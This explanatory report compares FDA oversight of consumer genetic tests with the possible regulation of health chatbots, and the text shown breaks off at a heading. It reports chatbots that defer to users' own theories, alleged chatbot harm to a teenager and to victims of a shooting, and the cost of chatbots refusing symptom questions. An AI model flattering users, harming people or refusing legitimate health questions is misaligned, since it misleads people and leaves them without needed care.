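Suppose people have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot about their symptoms, and 200 of them involve an emergency. The chatbot misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other conversations.

| | Chatbot says go to hospital | Chatbot says no need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No emergency | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
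| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The chatbot wrongly reassures 20 people who need hospital care. It sends 1,160 people to hospital, and roughly five in six of them (980) don't need to go. Its positive predictive value is therefore about 16%.

A company can reduce missed emergencies by making the chatbot more cautious, but this also increases false alarms. If the miss rate fell to 5% and the false-alarm rate rose to 20%, the chatbot would catch 10 more emergencies and send another 980 people to hospital unnecessarily, or 98 for each extra emergency caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed conditions are and how crowded the hospitals are. A regulator that limited only missed emergencies would encourage companies to send almost everybody to hospital.

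These figures also assume that people follow the chatbot's advice. If a fifth of the 180 people who were correctly warned stayed at home, another 36 emergencies would go untreated, raising the total from 20 to 56, although the model's miss rate would still be 10%.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of real health conversations with chatbots involve emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, nearly one in five of which involved personal symptoms or conditions, but we can't tell from that how many were urgent. Reassurance does affect behaviour. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* gives a survey estimate that about 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of chatbot advice. Some of them presumably didn't need to see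 one.

### Which failures are new

Many of these failures fit the measures that geneticists use.

| Failure | Measure | Genetic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot seizes on a minor detail and misunderstands the message | Analytical validity | A chip misreads a DNA letter |
| ChatGPT Health identifies a warning sign of respiratory failure but advises waiting a day or two | Clinical validity | A company reads a variant correctly but misjudges the risk |
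| A chatbot names the right condition, but the user disregards it | Clinical utility | A customer disregards a correct report |

Four other problems have no real counterpart in genetic testing. The first is that answers vary between runs. The GAO found one company contradicting itself about a variant because of a laboratory error, but chatbots normally generate text with some randomness. In January 2026 a *Washington Post* columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, gave ChatGPT Health his Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, and then a different grade each time he uploaded the same data, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026). His doctor considered him healthy. Removing the randomness doesn't make the advice right. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026), Harada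 made a model's answers more repeatable, but the model still underrated urgent symptoms.

A chatbot's advice also depends on what the user mentions. Doctors who write test cases include the facts they think matter, but a real user may type only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", an example from *CARE-Bench*. Tests built on the doctors' cases skip the step where users decide what to mention, and more than half of the Oxford conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely began to go wrong at that step.

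Chatbots can also lean towards the user's own theory, whereas a customer's opinion can't change the DNA in a saliva sample. Newsday reported that researchers judged half the answers that five chatbots, in versions that are now old, gave to 50 questions on misinformation-prone subjects to be problematic, partly because chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear. In the ChatGPT Health test, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases when a friend's or relative's opinion was added, up from 3.3% without it, though nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

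Finally, model updates change the chatbot, sometimes without any visible sign. Xiao and colleagues could record the model name that each website displayed, but not the exact version or its hidden instructions, so they couldn't tell whether an answer had changed between the two rounds of testing by chance or because the company had altered something.

### Which audit methods carry over

Of the methods used to check consumer genetic tests, the undercover purchase is the one that best suits chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues did much the same as the GAO when they kept the symptoms constant and varied the details around them. But an auditor of chatbots has to repeat each question many times, or ordinary variation in the answers will look like a response to the patient's race or sex. The auditor should also talk as a customer would. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend preparing the patient's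 replies in advance, so that the chatbot can ask questions and every product gets the same answers.

In September 2026, CBS News carried out a simpler outside audit of America.gov, a White House chatbot that promises answers only from official government sources. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), published the day after the launch, the physician Céline Gounder reported that it gave both right and wrong answers to her 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics. An audit this small can't establish an error rate. Even 37 correct answers to randomly chosen questions would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8%.

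It can also go out of date within days. The US government's chatbot, America.gov, at first contradicted some of President Trump's claims about the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An operator could change a chatbot's health answers just as quickly.

Comparing vendors' answers is easy, but the results are harder to interpret than they were in genetics. Two chatbots may differ simply because each sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Agreement can also mislead. All six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested tended to rate the asthma case without test results as less urgent than the official answer did. This may be a shared error, but the physician who reviewed the models' answers thought the official answer was debatable.

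That disagreement shows why the reference standard is the hardest method to transfer. The three doctors behind the ChatGPT Health test agreed closely with one another, yet another doctor still disputed their answer. Following real patients to see who turned out to be seriously ill would be more conclusive, but slow. Even the Oxford experiment, which didn't follow anyone over time, finished collecting data in October 2024 and didn't appear in print until February 2026, when ChatGPT Health was already running on a GPT-5 model.

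## Why did the FDA treat genetic reports as medical devices, and does the same reasoning cover chatbots?

The FDA treated genetic reports as medical devices because companies sold them as a way to detect and prevent disease. The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that helps people work out what is wrong with them, but the agency has so far not regulated the big consumer chatbots. OpenAI disclaims any diagnostic purpose, and lawyers disagree about how much a disclaimer counts when the seller knows how people actually use the product.

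### How the FDA decides what is a device

Under the legal definition, a medical device must be an instrument, machine, implant, laboratory reagent or "other similar or related article". Its seller must also intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. An ancestry test and a disease-risk test can use the same saliva and chip, but only the disease-risk test is a medical device, because its seller offers it for a medical purpose.

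The FDA looks for a seller's "objective intent", meaning the purpose that its words and conduct reveal, and doesn't have to accept the seller's own account of its intentions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the evidence can include labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, and the product's design and distribution. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that its labels and advertisements don't mention. The regulation defines "intended uses" for the FDA's labelling rules, but the agency takes the same approach when it decides whether a product is a device.

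A disclaimer is therefore one piece of evidence among several. It carries little weight if the advertising points the other way.

### The letters of 2010

Companies had been selling disease-risk reports for more than two years before the FDA told them plainly that it considered the reports medical devices. In May 2010 Pathway Genomics announced that it would sell its kits in Walgreens pharmacies. The FDA sent Pathway a letter, and Walgreens dropped the plan. On 10 June the agency wrote to five more companies. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Asserts Authority Over Genetic Test Products Sold Directly to Consumers* (2010) lists them as 23andMe, Navigenics, deCODE, Knome and Illumina.

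Illumina made the chips that deCODE and 23andMe used. It sold them for research and did not sell risk reports to the public. *Illumina Receives FDA Letter Regarding Research-Only Array* (Instrument Business Outlook, 2010) reported that the FDA considered the chip a device once it was part of those companies' businesses. The nearest equivalent today would be an FDA letter to a company that supplies the foundation model for someone else's health chatbot.

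The letter to deCODE shows how the FDA reasoned. The FDA (2010) pointed to deCODE's website, which advertised a reading of twelve common variants linked to breast cancer. The company acknowledged there that the test couldn't tell a customer whether she would get cancer, but promised that it could alert her to a possible genetic risk and "lead to early detection". The FDA gave more weight to that promise than to the disclaimer. "Consumers may make medical decisions in reliance on this information," it wrote, and deCODE had never submitted evidence of analytical or clinical validity.

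The FDA asked deCODE to act promptly and offered a meeting to discuss which tests needed review and what information the company would have to supply, but it did not order deCODE to stop selling. 23andMe (2010) told its customers about its own letter from the FDA in somewhat softer terms, saying the agency's view was that the service "may be subject to FDA regulation".

### The order to 23andMe

By November 2013 most of the competition had gone, and Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) called 23andMe the only substantial company left in the industry. It was still selling without authorisation, although it had been talking to the FDA for years. The two sides gave different accounts of those talks. MPR News' *FDA tells 23andMe to halt sales of genetic test* (2013) reported that company executives had said they first contacted the agency in 2007, before the launch,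 and that it took no interest until 2010. The FDA said it had been trying to help the company comply since July 2009, and counted more than 14 meetings and calls, hundreds of emails and dozens of written communications.

In July and September 2012 23andMe finally applied for clearance of several of its reports. It used a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA asked for more information about both applications. In January 2013 the company replied that it was completing its validation work and planning studies of its labelling that would take several months. The FDA never received the information, so it treated the applications as withdrawn. It heard nothing more from the company after May, but saw it start a new marketing campaign, with television commercials, for a growing list of reports.

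The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 22 November, begins with claims from 23andMe's website, which offered "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" and described the service as a "first step in prevention" that would let users take steps against diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. These claims established the intended use. Most of the uses were new to the FDA, and the law puts a new kind of device in the strictest class by default, so 23andMe needed either full premarket approval or a De Novo classification, the FDA's route for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device.

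Two kinds of report worried the agency most.

| Report | If the result is wrong | What the FDA feared |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA cancer risk | False alarm | Preventive surgery, preventive drugs or intensive screening that the customer does not need |
| BRCA cancer risk | False reassurance | The customer fails to recognise a real risk |
| Response to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots | Wrong level of sensitivity | The customer changes the dose alone and suffers a clot or a dangerous bleed |

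Doctors usually control warfarin's danger by checking patients' blood regularly and adjusting the dose. The FDA worried that a customer with a genetic report might skip the doctor. The same worry applies to a chatbot user who asks whether to halve a dose.

The FDA based its case on possible harms and missing evidence, and cited no customer who had been harmed. After many meetings with 23andMe, it still had no assurance that the company had validated the service analytically or clinically. Premarket review puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its test works.

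The agency told 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately until it had authorisation, and gave it 15 working days to reply. A warning letter isn't legally binding in itself, but the FDA can go to court if a company ignores one, and here it threatened seizure, an injunction and fines. In December 23andMe stopped giving health reports to anyone who had bought a kit on or after the date of the letter, and it didn't resume until the FDA began to authorise the reports in 2015. New customers could still buy ancestry reports and download their raw data, and earlier customers kept their health reports.

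### Where the FDA's authority ran out

Raw data was a large gap in the FDA's oversight. "We don't have an issue with people getting their own DNA data," said Alberto Gutierrez, who signed the warning letter, as quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA defends challenge to 23andMe* (2013). His concern was how companies interpreted it. This follows from the definition of a medical device, since a file of DNA letters with no medical claim attached has no obvious medical purpose. But a customer who could no longer get 23andMe's interpretation could download the file and take it to another website.

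Gutierrez's concern also applied to those websites, arguably more strongly, given the misread and mislabelled variants that Tandy-Connor and colleagues later found. But the order bound only 23andMe, and anyone could set up an interpretation website. A health chatbot widens this regulatory gap further, because a customer can ask it about a variant in the file without any company having to advertise a genetic interpretation service.

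The FDA also maintained that it had authority over laboratory-developed tests, but it mostly chose not to use it. A single laboratory designs, makes and performs such a test itself, usually because a doctor has ordered it. In 2010 the FDA told deCODE that its product didn't qualify as one because no single laboratory had developed and used it, and added that deCODE sent collection kits directly to consumers.

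In May 2024 the FDA changed its position and issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for these tests over four years. It expected the rule to affect about 79,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories. Laboratories and pathologists sued, and on 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal district judge in Texas, struck the rule down.

Papagiannopoulos, a lawyer, explains that the ruling in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* depended on the first part of the device definition. Judge Jordan read its list of instruments, machines and implants as a list of physical objects, and concluded that a laboratory test is a professional service. Similarly, a radiologist's X-ray machine is a device, but the radiologist's reading of the X-ray is not. Congress had also passed a separate law to regulate laboratories, which Jordan thought would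 have been largely pointless if the FDA already had the power to regulate them.

The government did not appeal. On 19 September 2025 the FDA published *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, which removed the 2024 wording from its regulations. Its central estimate was that the country would forgo about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save about $1.4 billion in costs, though the ranges around those figures overlapped. The law that governs laboratories sets standards for staff and quality control but doesn't cover clinical validity, so for most of these tests no federal regulator now checks whether the result predicts the disease.

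The ruling does not clearly exempt companies like 23andMe from device regulation. Jordan described tests ordered by a patient's doctor and performed by trained professionals in one laboratory, but consumer companies mail kits to people without a doctor's involvement.

It might matter more for chatbots, because a chatbot isn't a physical object and its seller can describe it as a service. An analysis in the National Law Review read the opinion as implying that software can't be a medical device, and warned of lawsuits to remove medical software from the FDA's authority. Papagiannopoulos also expects companies to try the argument. The law firm Covington, in *FDA's LDT Rule Struck Down by Federal District Court* (2025), listed diagnostic "software as a service" among the questions left open.

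The argument looks weak when applied to software in general. Congress has exempted certain kinds of medical software from the device definition, which would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device. Jordan used the same kind of reasoning about the laboratory law. His examples depended on a trained person performing the service, which a consumer chatbot lacks. A district court's reasoning also does not bind other courts.

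### Why the software exemption stops at doctors

One of those exemptions covers clinical decision support, software that helps a health professional decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease. To qualify, a program has to pass four tests, which Covington set out in a note on the FDA's latest guidance:

- It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous patterns such as a heart trace.
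- It must display or analyse medical information.
- It must support or give recommendations to a health professional.
- It must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

The last two conditions explain why patients are left out. A doctor who can see why a program suggests a drug can check the reasoning against their training and reject it. Most patients can't do that, as the Oxford experiment suggested.

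A program that fails these tests loses the exemption, but the FDA still has to show that it meets the definition of a device. A recipe app, for example, fails them because it gives no recommendations to doctors, but nobody intends it to diagnose anything.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Now the FDA will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria for the exemption. The agency also relaxed its position on some programs that calculate a patient's risk of disease.

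Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, give an example that resembles the early genetic tests. A program can predict a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and a doctor can use it without FDA review. The program does need review if it adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, or if it makes a prediction about the next 24 hours.

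The FDA can reverse this decision not to enforce the rules, and it has not found that the programs fall outside the law. The decision applies only to software for professionals. The agency proposed similar leniency for some patient software in drafts that preceded the 2022 guidance, but neither final version includes it. As Covington noted, the January guidance does not mention AI or address health chatbots or symptom checkers for consumers.

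A second document issued the same day covers "general wellness" products, such as fitness watches. A watch may now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the seller offers the estimate purely for wellness and makes no claims about disease. The watch can suggest that the wearer see a professional, but it can't describe the reading as abnormal or guide any specific medical action. A chatbot connected to the same watch could easily do either, because the wearer will ask what the reading means.

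### The lion

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, gave the clearest statement about consumer chatbots in a television interview in January, while promoting the new guidance. He said of products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google, we're not going to outrun that lion", as quoted in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that the agency would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns.

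In March 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary argued that society had already decided to accept occasional wrong medical answers from search engines and chatbots so that the technology could develop (Healthcare Brew, *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency*).

Makary had a practical point, because the FDA spent more than four years on one genetics company with a fixed list of reports, and it can't read every answer that ChatGPT gives. But "simply providing information" does not legally separate ChatGPT from 23andMe. A genetic report is also information, and the FDA stopped 23andMe from selling it because the company offered it for preventing disease.

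An interview doesn't bind the agency either. Makary had resigned by early June, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026). In August the FDA, under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported much of the approach but asked the agency not to apply it to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. People dispute whether consumer chatbots meet that definition.

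### Is ChatGPT Health a device despite its disclaimer?

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow and a Harvard law student, argue that these chatbots already meet the legal definition. They accept that OpenAI says its product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but point out that the FDA can look past a company's promotional statements to the product's design and known uses. OpenAI knows that people will ask about a lingering cough to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. It could have built the product to refuse such questions but chose not to, which they see as evidence of intent.

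The usual reply is that knowing about a use isn't the same as intending it. A company that sells kitchen knives knows that some buyers will open parcels with them, but that doesn't mean it sells them for that purpose. The FDA amended the regulation in 2021, partly to reassure companies on this point. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a free-market legal group, the amended regulation means that a company's knowledge of an unapproved use is not enough on its own to prove intent, although the FDA may consider it alongside other evidence.

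The current text protects OpenAI less than that summary suggests. The safeguard covers health care providers' use of a device that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. It was written with doctors in mind, who often use approved products for unapproved purposes. ChatGPT Health has no FDA authorisation, and the people asking it about their coughs are not health care providers. The safeguard therefore doesn't apply, but the rest of the sentence does, so a seller's knowledge may be evidence of intent.

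This does not prove Martin and Peile right, because evidence that the FDA can consider may not be enough to decide the question. If knowing about a use and not refusing it were enough, a search engine would be a medical device too. Their case is stronger when it includes what OpenAI says and builds.

| Evidence of intent | Genetic reports | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller promises | Early detection (deCODE), a "first step in prevention" (23andMe) | Help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments |
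| What the seller disclaims | The test can't tell a customer whether she will get cancer (deCODE) | Diagnosis and treatment |
| Design | Reports on named diseases | Access to medical records, and a model that OpenAI says is better at recognising when a user may need urgent care |
| Known use | Customers may make medical decisions based on the reports | Users ask about symptoms and whether to see a doctor |

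The FDA's case is weakest in the first row, because OpenAI promises much less than the genetics companies did. A company can learn from the 2013 letter to avoid phrases like "first step in prevention". The case is stronger in the design row, because recognising that a user needs urgent care is triage, and OpenAI has advertised its progress in doing this.

But there is a good argument against using that evidence. Any general assistant should recognize when someone describes a heart attack, and if doing so made it a medical device, companies would have a reason to make their chatbots worse at it. The refusals that Martin and Peile want also have a drawback, because a chatbot that won't discuss symptoms can't tell anyone to go to hospital.

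The FDA could probably defend a decision to treat ChatGPT Health as a device, but the law does not compel it to do so. Martin and Peile argue that the agency should be obligated to act, but the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA itself, that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A different commissioner could still reverse the policy without waiting for Congress, and OpenAI would then receive the kind of letter that 23andMe did.

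### The free-speech objection

Critics of the 2013 letter objected that a genetic report is just information about the customer's own body, and that the First Amendment protects the right to give and receive it. They could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of pharmacy records, in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The government's usual answer is that it regulates a product and uses the seller's words only as evidence of what the product is for. 23andMe complied with the letter instead of fighting it in court, so no judge decided which side was right about genetic reports.

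The objection is harder to dismiss for chatbots because they produce only words, while a genetic test also involves a laboratory reading that can be wrong.

The most important ruling so far came in a case that did not involve health advice. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that one of its chatbots had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, comparing its characters to those in video games. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). FIRE, a free-speech group that considered her analysis cursory, quoted her as saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech.

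Garcia's lawyers argued that a chatbot's output is speech only if a person means to express something by it. They relied partly on an old case about a talking cat, in which the judges remarked that the cat had no free-speech rights because it was not a person. The EFF, a digital rights group, replied that people make expressive choices when they build and use a chatbot, and that users have their own right to receive information. It warned that if the output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the government. The users' right is probably the part of this argument most relevant to health, since a person who asks about a lump wants the answer whether or not anyone meant to express something by it.

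Conway left the question open, and no appeal court reviewed her order because the parties settled in January 2026. Other cases may go further. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In a pending California case closer to health advice, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

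These plaintiffs are all seeking compensation after an injury. An FDA order like the one 23andMe received would stop a company from offering answers until the agency had approved the product, and American courts are generally more suspicious of restrictions before speech than of penalties after it. A company fighting such an order would have a better free-speech argument than Character Technologies had, particularly if the FDA tried to control what a general assistant may discuss. The agency would have a stronger case against a specific medical claim, such as a promise to detect disease early.

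## What did 23andMe have to prove before it could sell health reports again, and could a chatbot prove it?

23andMe had to show that its chip read each variant correctly, that published research linked the variant to the disease, and that ordinary people understood the report. It succeeded largely by promising much less than it had before the FDA's 2013 warning letter. A chatbot with one narrow job could pass similar tests, but an open-ended one could not, because nobody can list its answers in advance. The FDA has only begun to ask what should replace those tests.

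### The reports that came back

23andMe started with about the easiest report it could have chosen. In February 2015 the FDA authorised its carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder that causes short stature and a high risk of cancer. A wrong result could mislead a couple planning a family but wouldn't send a healthy customer for surgery. The FDA's announcement described two accuracy studies, of 123 and 105 samples. The company resumed health reporting that October with carrier reports for Bloom syndrome and other conditions.

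On 6 April 2017 the FDA authorised "genetic health risk" reports on ten conditions, including late-onset Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and hereditary thrombophilia, a tendency to form blood clots. For the first time since the warning letter, reports could tell new customers about their own risk of disease.

The old reports had tried to determine a customer's overall risk of developing a disease, and rival companies had reached conflicting answers. The new reports told customers only whether they had particular variants linked to a higher risk. The FDA's definition of the new class of test, reproduced in Innolitics' *PTA · Genetic Variant Detection And Health Risk Assessment System*, specifies that such a test "does not determine the person's overall risk of developing a disease". 23andMe never had to settle the old disagreements, because it had stopped making the kind of prediction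 that caused them.

In March 2018 the FDA authorised a 23andMe report on three BRCA variants that are relatively common among Ashkenazi Jews. Sequencing had confirmed these variants every time in the laboratory records that Tandy-Connor and colleagues studied. But researchers knew of more than 1,000 other BRCA variants, so a negative result meant little for most customers. 23andMe got clearance for 41 more in August 2023, many of them most common in African American, Hispanic and Asian communities, according to the company.

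Drug-response reports covering three genes followed in October 2018. Later clearances let the company connect the results to specific medicines, which were citalopram and clopidogrel in 2020 and simvastatin in 2023. The company's list does not include warfarin, the drug the FDA used as its example in 2013 when it described how such reports could be dangerous.

| Type of report | First authorised | Does a company need review for later reports of this type? |
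|---|---|---|
| Carrier status | 2015 | No, if it follows the rule for these tests |
| Genetic health risk | 2017 | Only for its first |
| Inherited cancer risk | 2018 | 23andMe got further clearances in 2019, 2022 and 2023 |
| Drug response | 2018 | 23andMe got further clearances in 2020 and 2023 |

### What the special controls required

The FDA authorised the 2017 reports through a De Novo classification, which put them in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. It attached special controls, which are conditions that every device in the class must meet. The controls cover five main subjects, and the FDA published them that November as section 866.5950 of its regulations.

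The company has to show that its readings are accurate by comparing them with a trusted method such as DNA sequencing. It also has to show that the same sample gives the same result when the operator, instrument or day changes.

For every variant, the company has to publish the evidence linking it to the disease, how common the variant is and how much it raises the risk in the relevant ethnic groups. The company posts this on a public website with its accuracy results so that outside scientists can check both.

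The company must tell customers that the test does not diagnose disease, describe their current health or determine whether they should take a medicine.

23andMe must warn customers that the test may miss other relevant variants, and that lifestyle and environment also affect risk. It must also tell them that another company might give them a different result because it tests different variants. The GAO's undercover buyers had received different results from different companies in 2010.

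A company must show that people understand its test materials. People who have never used the test read the materials and answer questions about them, and generally at least 90% must choose the right answer on each main concept.

The controls cover analytical validity, clinical validity and customers' understanding of their results. They don't require evidence of clinical utility, so 23andMe did not have to show that knowing the results made customers healthier.

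The FDA also excluded four uses from the class: prenatal testing, drug response, variants that make a disease almost certain when inherited from one parent, and cancer risk where a result might lead to harmful procedures or treatment. These exclusions follow the reasoning of the warning letter, and they meant that the 2018 BRCA and drug-response reports needed separate classes. The FDA did not publish the cancer order, *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System*, until August 2025.

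### One review, then many reports

Once the FDA has authorised a company's first genetic health risk test, the company can add other reports of the same type without premarket review. It must still meet the special controls, but the FDA does not check the evidence before the report goes on sale. BioCentury's *FDA to exempt some genetic tests from premarket review* reported in 2017 that the agency presented the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on consumer testing companies. Even a company's first carrier test is exempt, although FDA rules still apply.

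This arrangement is sensible for a chip because the first review shows that the company can validate a variant, weigh the research and write a clear report, and the next report requires much the same work. But a mistake in a later report may reach customers before any regulator sees it.

Even under this arrangement, 23andMe later sold some reports that the FDA had not reviewed. These were based on the company's own research and included one on the risk of type 2 diabetes. That report used a polygenic score, so it was more like the predictions of 2013 than the authorised reports were.

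For a chatbot, the equivalent would be for a regulator to review a company's testing methods once and then let it release new models. This is riskier than letting a company add a genetic report, because a new foundation model can change the answer to every question, while a new report on Parkinson's disease leaves the Alzheimer's report unchanged.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

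On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not policy or guidance, even in draft. According to the paper's web page, the agency did not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance came years later. The ideas in the new discussion paper would also apply only to software that is legally a device. The FDA did not say which health software that includes, so the dispute over ChatGPT Health is no closer to being settled.

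#### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests judging each function of a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence:

1. It gives information, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble.
2. It directs action, for example by strongly urging someone to seek emergency care.
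3. It takes action under a health professional's supervision.
4. It takes action alone.

A product that acts more independently than another isn't always riskier overall. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts alone, but its mistakes would usually do less harm than those of software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Among products that only give advice, the FDA puts advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy at the low end of risk and advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain at the high end. That example comes from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions.

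A chatbot's health advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make the advice less directive. A conversation may also begin with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA is considering judging the whole exchange. If it does, a company could not rely on a harmless opening answer.

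According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong. The Oxford experiment supports this concern, since users struggled to pick out the chatbots' correct suggestions.

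#### An exam for the product

A company can't test every question that users might ask, so the FDA borrowed an approach from medical training. Doctors qualify without seeing every possible case, by passing exams and then practising under supervision. The FDA calls its version of the exam "benchmarking" and proposes ten elements, of which a company would use those that suit its product.

| Element | What a test might look for |
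|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How quickly it urges care as symptoms develop, and whether it does so too often |
| Staying within its job | Whether users can trick or pressure it into other subjects, and whether it refuses too much |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
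| Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy and no coercion |
| Consistency | The same advice across repeated runs and rewordings |
| Fairness across groups | Performance with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Taking actions safely | Noticing software errors and checking with a person before an irreversible step |

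These elements cover most of the chatbot failures that researchers have found, including inconsistent answers and misplaced confidence. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model. It would choose the methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same independence rule to an AI grader.

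But the FDA has not explained how to choose the pass marks. *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), by the device regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz, argues that the agency should have addressed this question before discussing testing methods. The FDA does suggest comparing a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). It also asks whether to compare some products with the care a person would otherwise get, which may be late or none at all, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That comparison would suit OpenAI's argument about people who cannot reach a doctor, but a company making this argument would still have to show that its chatbot beats an internet search, which the chatbots in the Oxford study failed to do.

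#### Five ways to confirm the result

A good exam score may not carry over to real use, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". The FDA describes five approaches to this, from least to most rigorous, and each has a weakness when applied to consumer chatbots.

| Approach | How it works | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The company runs the product on past patients' information | Those patients can't answer new follow-up questions |
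| Shadow deployment | The product runs during real care, but nobody acts on its output | What a patient would do with the advice |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | What untrained people forget to mention |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the product's work on real cases | Whether the patient understood the advice |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow people who use the product, sometimes in a randomised trial | How a newer model behaves once the study ends |

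The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study, which is reasonable for software that drafts a report for a radiologist to check. But it looks like a mistake for a chatbot that tells the public whether to go to hospital, because the other four approaches would mostly miss the problem that the Oxford researchers needed untrained users to discover.

#### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

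The paper's most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The company could look for "drift", a decline in performance as the users or the software change.

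Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is strong for products that change as often as chatbots do. Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has offered a similar trade for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept one.

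Monitoring also has limits. Suppose a model update triples the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 health conversations to 3 in 1,000. Clinicians who review 500 conversations a week would find about three errors every two weeks instead of one, which could easily be chance. If they reviewed 10,000 a week, they would find about 30 errors a week instead of 10 and would probably notice at once. Meanwhile, a product with a million health conversations a day would be making 3,000 serious errors a day. Reviewers also see only the conversation, so they usually can't tell whether the user later had a heart attack.

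The FDA is already trying a similar trade on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use without the usual premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

#### A confidential file on the model

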